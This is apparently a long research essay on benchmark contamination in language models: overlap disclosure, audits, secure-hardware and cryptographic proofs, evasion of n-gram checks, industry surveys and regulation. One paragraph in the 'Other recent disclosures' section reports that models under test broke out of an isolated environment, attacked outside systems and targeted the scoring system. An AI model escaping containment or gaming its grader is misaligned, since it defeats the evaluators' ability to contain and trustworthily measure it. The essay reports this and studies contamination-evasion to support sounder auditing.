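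Removing test material from training data can also put a developer at a disadvantage. AI2 introduced decon partway through developing its training mix, and it suspects that later versions improved more than their scores suggest, because contaminated data had helped only the earlier ones. The Institute of Foundation Models removed 66,296 documents that matched MMLU questions. At the end of midtraining, an intermediate stage, its largest model scored 89.5% on MMLU, while four competing models scored between 89.7% and 92.8%. The competitors had completed later stages of training, which may explain the gap. But the comparison doesn't include overlap figures for them, so readers can't tell whether exposure to the test helped.

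This objection is about incentives, not feasibility, and it depends on how readers treat a missing figure. If they took it as a sign of high overlap, the company with the least overlap would gain by publishing, then the company with the next least, and so on, until only companies with high overlap had a reason to withhold their figures. Readers seldom make that assumption now, because many don't know that the figure exists, and those who do can't easily compare results from different methods or verify them.

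The protocol's failure to spread fits this explanation, and Zhang and colleagues blame a lack of incentives. They had a stake in the protocol's success, though, and the developers that stayed out may have had other reasons, including legal ones. However, when the group contacted developers for its later survey, Writer, Alibaba and Apple supplied information they had not previously published. If a request was enough to get it, cost and secrecy can hardly have held these three back.

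The only practical objection that fully justifies withholding an overlap figure is that the developer no longer has the data or the records, and this applies only to particular models. Computing and staff costs limit how thoroughly a developer can search for overlap, and copyright and privacy limit how much detail it should report. An overlap figure does reveal something about the training data, namely that it contained passages from a public test. Even with cheaper software, developers that publish first will be at a disadvantage unless customers, conferences or governments expect the figure from every developer at once.

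## Who should check the reported figures

Even if every developer published overlap figures, the developers would have a conflict of interest. The company that gains from a high score would also calculate the figure readers use to decide how far to discount it, and would do so from data that nobody else can see.

Scores are easier to check than overlap figures. The research group Epoch AI ran GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on models released between 2023 and 2025, and most of the scores developers had reported were close to its own. But rerunning a test can't reveal overlap, because a model that has memorised the answers gets the same inflated score no matter who runs the test.

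### How a figure can be wrong

An overlap figure may be too low because of an honest error. The developer might search the wrong files, or its software might mishandle a benchmark's format, as AI2's program did with SQuAD. The figure may also be too low because the developer tried several definitions of a match and published the one that found the least overlap, though everything in the report could still be true. In the worst case, the developer falsifies the report by inventing the number or leaving out data that it knows contains the test.

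A checker who repeated the developer's search for overlap with the same program and data would expose an invented figure, but not a method chosen because it finds little overlap. Exposing that choice takes a search by a different method. Neither search would cover data that the developer had hidden, so the checker also needs evidence that the data being searched is what the model was trained on.

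| Arrangement | Honest error | Convenient method | False reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting with outside spot checks | Only if large | Partly, if the developer describes its method | Only if large |
| Open training data | Yes, if somebody looks | Yes | Yes, unless the release is incomplete |
| Auditor with confidential access | Usually | Yes, if the auditor chooses the method | Yes, unless the developer hides data |
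| Benchmark and leaderboard operators | Rarely | Partly, by requiring one method | Rarely |
| Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs | Not if the approved program has the error | Not if the developer chooses the program | Yes, if they cover all the training |

### Self-reporting with spot checks

Zhang and colleagues favour the first arrangement, in which the developer calculates the figure by its preferred method and outsiders use black-box detection, canary strings, and private or new tests as a "sanity check".

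Suppose a developer reports 2% overlap on a public mathematics test. Its model scores 85% on that test but only 60% on a private one of the same difficulty. By the mixture formula, 2% overlap can add at most two points to a score, so it can't explain a 25-point gap. The developer may have trained the model on similar problems, or its search may have missed much of the overlap. Outsiders can then ask the developer whether either explains the gap.

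Spot checks could start at once because they need no new institution or permission from the developer. But they are not sensitive enough to catch modest understatement. A typical statistical detector would usually miss a 10% overlap on a 500-item benchmark, so a developer that reported 1% would probably not be caught.

### Open data and the GPQA case

When a developer releases its training data, anyone can repeat the search by any method. In July 2026 this exposed a serious mistake in Soofi S, a German-English model with 31.6 billion parameters from a publicly funded German consortium. The revised technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), describes what happened.

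The team had built a dataset called QA-base by paraphrasing the training questions of 25 standard benchmarks in English and German. It had disclosed this form of practising for the test. Shortly after the release, people examining the dataset found that it also contained paraphrases of GPQA's test questions, including those in GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually cite. One of the team's developers replied that openness had made the discovery possible.

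The mistake happened because the website Hugging Face gives GPQA's only file the default name "train", although GPQA has no training questions. The team's software chose files by name, so it selected the test questions as training material. When the team rechecked QA-base, it found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. The team had not reported scores on those three, but it disclosed the mistake in case other people tested the model on them.

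The model went through QA-base ten times during annealing, a late stage of training on high-quality data, and its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The team had been tracking the scores and saw nothing odd, because the rise was gradual and other scores rose too, including an 18.3-point gain on HumanEval. Droste and colleagues conclude that this kind of slow inflation looks just like real improvement. Some or even most of the 11-point rise on GPQA Diamond may have been genuine, so it is not an estimate of the effect of contamination.

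The developer was right to credit openness, but the details of the release mattered too. QA-base held only about 330 million tokens before repetition, and the team had published it separately with a description of its purpose, so nobody had to search 27 trillion tokens for traces of GPQA. If the same questions had been scattered through an unlabelled release of that size, they might still be unnoticed.

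An overlap figure might not have revealed the problem. The questions were paraphrases and the dataset was partly in German, so an n-gram search could have missed many of them and produced a reassuringly low percentage. The case is therefore better evidence for releasing data than for publishing figures, the two options in the Stanford proposal.

The team removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for every model it had compared, and released a corrected dataset. These steps did not change the trained model, so its GPQA scores remain unreliable. For future models, the team will check each benchmark file against a list based on the original publications and search the final training data for n-gram overlap with its tests. The list directly addresses the mistake, but the n-gram search could miss the same paraphrases again.

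Even this release left out a commercial archive of German newspapers, which made up 1.3% of the data for the first phase of training, because the licence did not allow the team to redistribute the text. Relying on openness is also unfair, because a company with private data could make the same mistake with the same label and outsiders would probably never find it.

### Auditors with confidential access

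Companies that won't publish their data could let an auditor or a government institute search it under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would choose the method, run or supervise the search, and publish only the results. It could also read samples of the data and interview staff, which might uncover problems that a search program isn't designed to find, such as a mislabelled file.

An auditor cannot easily tell whether the developer has shown them all the data. In the two-party protocol that the Stanford group tried, the developer ran the search itself, so the outside party could not have noticed a missing dataset. An auditor on site could do better by comparing the data with the training records. For example, Soofi S processed 25,165,824 tokens per step over 794,728 steps in its main training phase, or almost exactly 20 trillion tokens. If a company's logs recorded that total but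 its files held only 15 trillion, the auditor would want to know where the other 5 trillion came from.

Checking token totals won't reveal a small dataset. QA-base, counting all its repetitions, made up about 0.05% of the data the team assembled for annealing. Counting tokens in different ways could easily produce a 1% discrepancy, which would be 19 times the size of QA-base. To find such a dataset, an auditor needs the full list of sources and some way to confirm that the training software read nothing else.

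The checker may also lack independence. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and an institute that depends on voluntary access may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. Legal powers to compel access would make the institute less dependent on the company's cooperation.

*Cove*, a paper at ICML 2026, describes how to make audits both verifiable and confidential as an open problem, because developers and auditors each hold material they can't reveal to the other. *Auditor in a box*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests a workaround in which an open-source language model does the checking inside secure hardware, so that an outside auditor could repeatedly check a company's internal practice. Such a model could search training data for paraphrased test questions without any person reading the data. It would make some mistakes, as GPT-4 probably did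 when Yang and colleagues used it to judge paraphrases.

### Benchmark and leaderboard operators

The people who run benchmarks and leaderboards could refuse to list a model without an overlap report, and require every developer to use the same search for overlap. A shared search would prevent developers from choosing a convenient method, at least for the leaderboards that require it, and would make the figures comparable, which the Stanford proposal leaves for later.

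Operators already decide which tests to keep running. By September 2026, the testing company Vals AI had stopped running new models on GPQA Diamond because the best scores were around 95%, according to the company's *GPQA Diamond* page. With scores that high, the test could no longer separate the leading models. Contamination was not the reason, but an operator could retire a contaminated benchmark in the same way.

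Few operators have access to developers' training data, but those without it can still search public collections that many developers draw on. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* does this for a growing list of tests that anyone can add to. It finds between 1.5% and 40.1% of SQuAD in these collections, depending on which one it searches.

For HellaSwag, the monitor finds no more than 0.1% overlap in any of the collections listed. Meta reported 85% overlap for Llama 3.1, but it searched different data and counted much shorter runs of text as matches. An outside check is useful only if it applies a stated definition of overlap to the same data the developer searched.

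A leaderboard operator's main sanction is to exclude a developer's models, and this may be a weak one. Developers mostly announce their scores on their own websites, and a leaderboard that left out the leading models would lose many of its readers.

### Proofs from secure hardware

Technical proofs are meant to replace trust in the developer with trust in a device or in mathematics. The more developed approach uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents other software on the machine can't read or change. The processor records a fingerprint, or hash, of the program and the data it used. This short code changes if anyone alters the file. The processor then signs the record with a key that the machine's owner can't copy.

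*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) shows how to link several of these signed records. One record could state that a particular search program found 3% of a benchmark in data with a certain fingerprint. A second could state that training on data with the same fingerprint produced a particular model. Together they would show that the 3% applied to that model, without revealing the data. The researchers did not test an overlap search, but they certified a similar calculation, the distribution of an attribute across a dataset.

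Training software reads its data in random order, which would normally change the fingerprint. The researchers avoid this by fingerprinting each record together with its position in the dataset, then multiplying the results. The product is the same in any order, but it changes if a record is missing or altered.

The extra time depends on whether the data fits in the secure memory. When it did, the researchers analysed BookCorpus, a collection of novels, in 339 minutes, with almost no slowdown. When the machine read the books from disk as needed, the analysis took 577 minutes instead of 332. Leading developers' training sets are far too large for memory, so analysing them would require the slower method, but the delay would be small compared with training time.

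The main limitation is scale. The researchers certified a training run only for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on a single graphics processor. Soofi S is about 250 times as large and was trained on up to 512 processors. For fine-tuning and testing, the researchers worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

The method also assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware, which is a significant gap here because the developer is under suspicion and may own the machines. Developers that rent machines from a cloud provider would have less opportunity to tamper. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that people who study verification often consider hardware robust but slow to introduce. A device also cannot certify a training run that finished without it.

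Developers and auditors have made more progress with certifying tests. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran benchmarks on Llama 3.1 inside secure hardware, so that neither the model's owner nor the auditor had to trust the other with its material. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a similar trial with a commercial model, Gemini Flash Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The trial hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the questions came from unpublished sets held by Singapore's AI safety institute and the industry group MLCommons.

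This prevents one way tests leak, because the developer never receives the questions. It can't show whether the model had already been trained on them or their sources, and it doesn't help with the public benchmarks that the Stanford proposal covers.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a model resulted from training on a particular dataset, and that a search of that dataset found the reported overlap. Readers would not have to trust a chip or an auditor.

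Proving a whole training run takes far too long to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition model. At that rate, proving the 794,728 steps in the main phase of Soofi S's training would take nearly 23 years, even if its steps were no larger than VGG-11's.

Liang and colleagues therefore have the developer prove a test result instead. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how the model did on them. If the developer saw the questions before making the commitment, it could adjust the model to fit them. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with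 13 billion.

If the auditor writes new questions, the method gives a trustworthy estimate of the model's ability on unseen problems, which is what readers ultimately want. It could also prove the probability a model assigns to the text of an old test item, which would give black-box detectors the probabilities that companies tend to withhold. But Liang and colleagues do not try to prove what was in the training data.

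*ZKPROV* (2025) comes closer, with proofs that tie a model's response to the dataset its developer claims to have used, again without proving every step. To rule out overlap, though, a developer would have to prove that its model learned from a clean dataset and from nothing else.

| Method | What it certifies | Largest model shown | Covers the original training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | A complete training run | 124 million parameters | Yes |
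| Secure hardware (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | Fine-tuning and test results | 8 billion parameters | No |
| Secure hardware (Isaac and colleagues) | A private test | Gemini Flash Lite | No |
| Cryptographic proof (Liang and colleagues) | A test result | 13 billion parameters, main calculations only | No |

### Why a fixed rule can be gamed

All these arrangements need a rule for what counts as overlap. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a developer could satisfy any reasonable n-gram rule and still teach a model the text that the rule is meant to detect. Percy Liang co-wrote both this paper and the Stanford proposal.

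They first tested cases where no one was trying to cheat. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word after seeing the first half. Then they removed every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still finish about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. When they used a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models could still finish about 1%.

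Next they tried to defeat the rule. They took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens with random ones, often enough to break up every long match. In others they switched letters between upper and lower case, which changes the tokens completely. After a little training on these copies, many models could reproduce the original almost perfectly, even though it shared no n-gram of the chosen length with the training data.

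The method works because each copy is damaged in different places, so the model can learn from one copy what is missing in another. A model with just 0.5 billion parameters succeeded even when each token had a 50% chance of being replaced, and larger models generally did better. Cutting the text into short pieces mostly failed.

A dishonest developer that knew an auditor's rule in advance could prepare its training data to pass. Liu and colleagues have no evidence that any company does this, and they tested whether models could recite a passage, not whether their benchmark scores rose. Shortening the n-grams would not solve the problem, because it would flag more and more ordinary phrases. A proof from secure hardware would not solve it either, because the processor would correctly certify that the approved search had found nothing.

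One remedy, following the order of steps in Liang and colleagues' protocol, is for the developer to publish a fingerprint of its training data before the auditor chooses the search method. The developer could then no longer tailor the data to the method, although it could still guess which methods were likely. A fixed rule would still be useful for the published figure because it makes figures comparable and catches honest mistakes. The auditor's search would supplement it.

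Auditors can also ask where the data came from. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule's underlying weakness is that it ignores what information went into making the data, rather than how it compares texts. Anyone who produces thousands of damaged copies of a test must have the test. An auditor could ask for a list of every dataset that staff made from benchmark files, and examine those datasets closely. At the Soofi consortium, that list would have included QA-base.

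### Are unchecked figures worthless?

Most of these arrangements will take years to set up, if they ever appear. A sceptic could argue that, until then, a company willing to inflate its score will also understate its overlap, so readers learn nothing from its overlap figure.

High overlap figures are believable without an outside audit, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own overlap. When Meta reported 98% for AGIEval, readers didn't need an auditor to tell them the figure wasn't chosen to make Meta look good. Honest companies that measured overlap would also find and report some problems they had not known about.

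The objection is much stronger for low figures, which make a score look good. The best reply is that a published figure is a specific claim that someone may later refute. Zhang and colleagues mention accusations that OpenAI's o3 model had "cheated" on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, which OpenAI denied. They argue that disputes like this can drag on because outsiders' methods are too uncertain to settle them. A published figure would at least have given both sides a definite statement to test.

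The risk of exposure deters lying only if it is large enough. Suppose a company would gain *B* by understating its overlap and lose *C* if it were exposed, and the chance of exposure is *d*. The company benefits from lying, on average, if *B* is greater than *dC*. If the chance of exposure is only 10%, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain to make honesty the better choice. Spot checks, audits and former employees who talk all increase *d*. A signed, detailed report increases *C*, because a company can more easily excuse a vague statement than a false number.

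This works only if the claim is precise. "We found no significant contamination" is almost impossible to disprove, because the company can decide later what it meant by "significant". OpenAI's 0% for GPT-4 on Codeforces was more precise, but it covered only recent contests, so the model's success on older problems could not refute it. The Soofi team's claim that QA-base contained only training questions was easy to test, because anybody could open the files and see that it was untrue.

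Refuting a reported figure also requires the evidence to be preserved. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its training data on the day it releases a model, then keep the data. A court or auditor that later obtained the files could confirm that they were the same ones. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the files' contents and would take little time to compute. In the experiment by Chantasantitam and colleagues, an ordinary fingerprint of BookCorpus took about three seconds, and at that speed 75 terabytes of text would take about 12 hours. The fingerprint would prevent the developer from secretly replacing the files after somebody asked to see them, but it would not prove that the developer had trained on those files and no others.

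## What developers disclose now, and who could require more

Outsiders can test a published overlap figure, but few developers publish one. A 2024 survey found that fewer than a third of developers disclosed enough about overlap, and a stricter check a year later found that none did.

### The 2024 survey

Zhang and colleagues surveyed the main language model from each of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. They started from the leaderboard for Stanford's HELM benchmarks and added other influential models. For each model, they gathered the documents that reported scores on public tests, searched them for words such as "contamination" and "overlap", and read the passages they found.

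A model passed if anyone could download its training data. Otherwise, its developer had to publish overlap figures for the tests it cited and describe its method clearly. The survey did not judge whether the method was a good one. Nine models passed and 21 failed. (The paper's text gives 23 failures, but its table lists 21.)

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed with open training data | Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE, StarCoder 2 |
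| Passed with a published analysis | GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Palmyra X V3, Apple Intelligence |
| Failed because the method was unclear | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Failed with no analysis | 20 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Phi 3 |

Of the 26 developers that kept their training data private, only five passed. The group contacted every developer that failed on a first reading, and Writer, Alibaba and Apple responded with new information. Some of the five might have failed if the group hadn't asked for more.

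The standard was also lenient. Apple passed because it had filtered test material out of its training data, though for only half of the benchmarks it reported.

### No company met the 2025 standard

The next systematic check was *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December. It scored companies on 100 questions about how openly they develop and sell AI, including a new question on train-test overlap. Of the 13 companies it covered, 12 had published capability scores for their main model, but none earned the point for overlap.

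The *IBM Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the exact requirement. A company must report overlap for "every capability evaluation for which the developer reports results", along with its general method. A sample answer gives a percentage for each of four benchmarks and a link to the procedure, so a company could meet the requirement in a few lines.

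All 12 companies had also been in the 2024 survey, and four had passed it. OpenAI passed with GPT-4 but did not earn the point with o3. Meta passed with Llama 3.1 but not Llama 4, Alibaba with Qwen2 but not Qwen 3, and Writer with Palmyra X V3 but not Palmyra X5.

The two tests differ, so their results alone don't establish a sharp decline. The 2025 test requires an overlap figure for every benchmark, so the GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 reports would probably have failed it too. OpenAI had no figure for GPT-4 on HellaSwag, and Meta could not produce a usable estimate for Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro. The comparison does show that companies that had done this work once were not doing it consistently a year later.

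The two checks are not fully independent either. Kevin Klyman, Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Stanford proposal and the Index, so the Index measures companies against a standard that some of its creators proposed.

IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the Index's history, but when Stanford CRFM asked about train-test overlap, IBM said it had not measured it for its Granite 3 models. It promised a figure for Granite 4. IBM did publish scores on 12 benchmarks, including 80.89 on GSM8K and 89.73 on HumanEval. It was also one of only two companies to disclose what its model cost to build, which it estimated at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing.

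A company that reveals its spending is unlikely to be withholding an overlap figure out of general secrecy. IBM hadn't calculated one. Some other companies may not have calculated theirs either. If so, outsiders who want those figures would first have to persuade the companies to search for overlap.

### An audit of 41 documents

For their August 2026 paper, Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 reports by third-party testers. The coders looked at the first capability score in each document's main text and recorded whether the document fully described, partly described or left out the precautions against each of the five types of contamination.

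After exclusions, 38 documents remained. The table shows how many of them covered each type for the score in question.

| Type of contamination | Fully described | Fully or partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% |

The row for acquired contamination covers only the 21 documents in which the model could have accessed outside information during the test. No document fully described precautions against all five types of contamination.

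The 5% for direct contamination is two documents, and even those may not have given an overlap figure, because a document could also qualify by describing a canary string or a test set kept out of the training data. On the other hand, the coders ignored everything after the first score, so a system card with a careful overlap analysis of its tenth benchmark would still count as having none. The audit therefore shows the information that accompanies a typical score, not the best information in each document.

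The coders often disagreed. The audit measures their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.33 for direct contamination and ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items the coders recorded. When one coder repeated some of the work, the two attempts had a kappa of 0.84, so carelessness is not the main explanation.

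Some of the low kappa values are misleading. The coders gave the same answer on derivative contamination 79% of the time, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly every answer was "absent" and they would have agreed about that often by chance. Other disagreements were real: in 10 of 35 documents, the coders did not name the same benchmark as the source of the first score. One of the paper's authors then settled 98 of the 280 answers, including those used for the percentages above.

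The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the broad finding is more reliable, because both coders found few full descriptions of anything and agreed most on what was absent. By comparison, the two people who scored each answer for the Transparency Index agreed 89.4% of the time, perhaps because its questions were more specific.

System cards disclosed the least of the three kinds of document. Angulo and colleagues suggest this is because a card covers dozens of tests in limited space. That explains why the main text gives little detail, but a developer could put a table of overlap figures in an appendix.

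### Three benchmarks in one system card

Some recent system cards discuss contamination at length, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. Two pages of a third-party online summary, *Section 6* and *SWE-bench*, describe how the company handled three benchmarks whose material was likely in its training data.

| Benchmark | What Anthropic did | Outcome |
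|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (programming) | Used a Claude model to estimate how likely it was that each solution came from memory | Published the score |
| CharXiv (questions about charts in scientific papers) | Wrote new versions of the questions | Published the score |
| MMMU-Pro (college-level questions with images) | Found many of the images in its training data | Left out the score |

For SWE-bench, the Claude model compared each solution with the original human-written fix. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would have produced. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the solutions that seemed most likely to be memorised, using stricter and looser cutoffs. Mythos Preview stayed ahead of the other models at every cutoff.

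This is good evidence that copied solutions do not explain the model's lead, but weaker evidence that prior knowledge played no part. A model could remember one crucial detail, as GPT-5.2 did with a parameter name, and use it in a solution otherwise unlike the original.

On CharXiv, Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on the new versions, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. But the new questions may have been slightly easier, and exposure to the originals may have helped with both versions, as it did in the experiments by Opoku and Banahene.

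Anthropic could not do the same for MMMU-Pro because new questions of equal difficulty were too hard to write. Many of the test's images had also appeared in textbooks and on homework websites, so the company left the score out, which the Stanford proposal allows.

In some ways these checks are more useful than an overlap percentage, because they estimate how much exposure affected the scores. But they don't show how much of SWE-bench or CharXiv was in the training data. Anthropic also chose a different method for each benchmark, so its results would be hard to compare with another company's.

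### Other recent disclosures

Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated the alignment section to identify which alignment tests it had built after training the model. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This disclosure is close to the Stanford proposal, because the training data can't have contained tests that didn't exist yet. However, the update doesn't cover the capability scores that companies use to promote their models.

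Those capability scores prompted a different complaint. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a note on OpenAI's launch page saying that each score is "the maximum at any effort". Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that companies can raise scores by rerunning tests under different conditions. They also said that the system card didn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests. An overlap figure would not help with either problem, because a company can pick its best run even on a test its model has never seen.

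The Transparency Index is the most recent systematic check of Google and Meta. Neither company's main model of May 2025, Gemini 2.5 for Google and Llama 4 for Meta, earned the point for train-test overlap.

Other disclosures concern what models did during a test. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a computer-security benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and attacked outside systems. OpenAI had relaxed its safety settings for the test. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that they were targeting the scoring system. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of one category of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Developers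 will evidently report embarrassing facts about a test when they see a safety risk.

Companies also promote their models with claims that aren't based on benchmarks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. An open problem has no published answer to memorise, so solving one is strong evidence of ability. Formalising a known proof is less clear evidence, because the proof and related formal mathematics are public. The Stanford proposal covers neither claim, since it applies only to scores on public test sets.

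### The CursorBench score

A dispute in July 2026 showed that disclosing overlap doesn't settle what to do about it. CursorBench is a programming benchmark from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software. According to a note published with the results, Grok 4.5's training data included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code, which helped the model on the test. People then disagreed about whether the score should have been published.

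The note gave readers a specific reason to discount the score, which few developers provide. But the note can easily be left out when the score appears in a chart or headline, and readers who see only the number will compare it with other models' scores without discounting it. Anthropic avoided this problem by leaving out its MMMU-Pro score, as OpenAI had done with some of GPT-3's scores.

A clean-subset score would have been better if enough tasks were unaffected. If the whole benchmark depended on the leaked code, there would have been no clean subset, and the only choices would have been a clearly marked score or no score. If the snapshot contained the code behind the tasks but not the tasks themselves, the contamination was derivative, and keeping the test questions private would not have prevented it.

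### What existing rules require

Conferences, standards bodies and governments already ask developers or researchers for related information. The table shows how close the main texts come to requiring an overlap figure.

| Text | What it asks for | Does it require a public overlap figure? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | Training and test details, such as "data splits" | No | The conference's reviewers |
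| NIST's AI 800-2 | Good practice in running and reporting automated benchmarks | No, because it is voluntary | Nobody |
| EU training-data summary | A "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" | No | The European Commission's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Documentation of data and tests, mainly for regulators | No | The AI Office |
| California's AB 2013 | A "high-level summary of the datasets" | No | No enforcer named |

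### Conferences, leaderboards and standards bodies

The NeurIPS checklist dates from when researchers split their own data into training and test sets. Its question about "data splits" would reveal overlap in that kind of experiment, but most authors who test a commercial model can't know what its developer trained it on, so they couldn't report an overlap figure if conferences required one. Conferences could instead require the figure only from authors who built the model, and ask everyone else to state whether the model's developer has published one.

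Like medical journals, conferences can reject papers that leave out required information, but they have little power over launch announcements. A conference rule would mainly make overlap figures standard in research papers, which might make their absence from a launch announcement more noticeable.

Leaderboard operators are closer to the scores that customers see. They could add a column showing whether each developer has published an overlap figure, without excluding those that haven't. The Stanford group is well placed to try this because it runs the HELM leaderboard.

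Standards bodies could settle the questions of method that the Stanford proposal leaves open, such as what counts as a match and which stages of training to search. Existing formats for documenting models and tests offer them little to build on. Angulo and colleagues compared their own form with several of these formats and found that model cards, on which many developers base their documentation, do not cover contamination, and that Evaluation Cards, a 2026 proposal, cover it in a single line.

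NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026. NIST can't make companies follow its advice, but its voluntary standards have sometimes become compulsory. In 2017, for example, a presidential order required US government agencies to use its cybersecurity framework. Agencies that buy AI could require suppliers to follow a NIST method for measuring overlap.

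### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has stronger enforcement than any other text in the table. Any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of the model's training data, using a template from the AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they don't comply.

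The template covers broad categories, such as public datasets, web crawls, licensed data and synthetic data. Companies have to name only the larger public datasets, and a benchmark is far too small to qualify. Even QA-base, the Soofi team's set of paraphrased questions, was a tiny fraction of that project's data. A company could complete the template accurately without mentioning that it had trained on a test.

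OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to the original model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Covering them all with one document may be reasonable for a broad description of data sources, but an overlap figure would need updating whenever a new release involved further training. A company could add a few thousand test questions during that training without changing the broad description.

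Thirteen independent experts, including Bommasani, wrote the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign and use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for signatories to document how they collected and filtered their training data and how they tested their models. For the most capable models, its criteria for a sound evaluation include keeping test data out of training.

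Most of this documentation goes to the AI Office, not the public. As Wan and colleagues note, the code only encourages companies to "consider whether the documented information can be disclosed". At the time of the Index, seven of the 13 companies had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. None of them published the overlap figures the Index checked for, but the code was only a few months old, so this is weak evidence of its long-term effect.

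The AI Office may nevertheless be able to obtain the figures. The Act lets the Commission ask companies for information it needs to check their compliance, and judging whether a risk evaluation was sound requires knowing about overlap. For example, if a company concluded from a test that its model could not help with a cyberattack, the Office would want to know whether overlap had affected the result. This would help regulators, but customers reading a launch announcement would still see only the score.

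### California's training-data law

AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from, when they collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. It covers systems released since 2022, except for a few kinds, such as those developed only for national security.

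One part of the law is relevant to overlap because it requires developers to state whether they did any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the data, and for what purpose. A company that removed test questions would presumably have to describe that, while one that left them in would have nothing to report under this heading. As a result, the law could reveal more about the developers who took more care.

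The law names no regulator and sets no penalty, but the state's attorney general could probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair business practices. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. That argument would be weaker against a requirement to publish an overlap figure, which reveals much less than a list of sources.

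### The case for a voluntary norm

Zhang and colleagues ask for a professional norm of reporting overlap. The best argument against making it a legal requirement is that there is no agreed way to measure overlap. If a law had defined overlap in 2024 as a match of 13 consecutive tokens, companies would now have little reason to develop a better measure.

Besides the three developers that responded in 2024, there is some other evidence that asking companies to disclose more works. For the 2025 Index, Wan and colleagues sent each company a draft of its results, and the companies' corrections and additional disclosures raised their scores by an average of almost ten points. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, some for the first time. A year earlier, 11 of 16 companies that had made a commitment on this to the US government had published nothing about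 it.

Customers may be able to apply more pressure than researchers. In the Index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build products on a model. None of the four published overlap figures, so their customers have probably not been asking for them. A large buyer could require them in its contracts.

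In many countries, consumer-protection law forbids companies to make misleading claims about their products, even voluntary ones. A company that knowingly published a false overlap figure to support its score could therefore already be breaking the law.

### The case for compulsion

The main argument for requiring disclosure is that voluntary disclosure has had time to work and has mostly failed. More than a year after the Stanford proposal appeared, no company met the Index's standard. Companies have also become less willing to report to the Index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. The average score fell from 58 to 41 out of 100, partly because the questions were harder.

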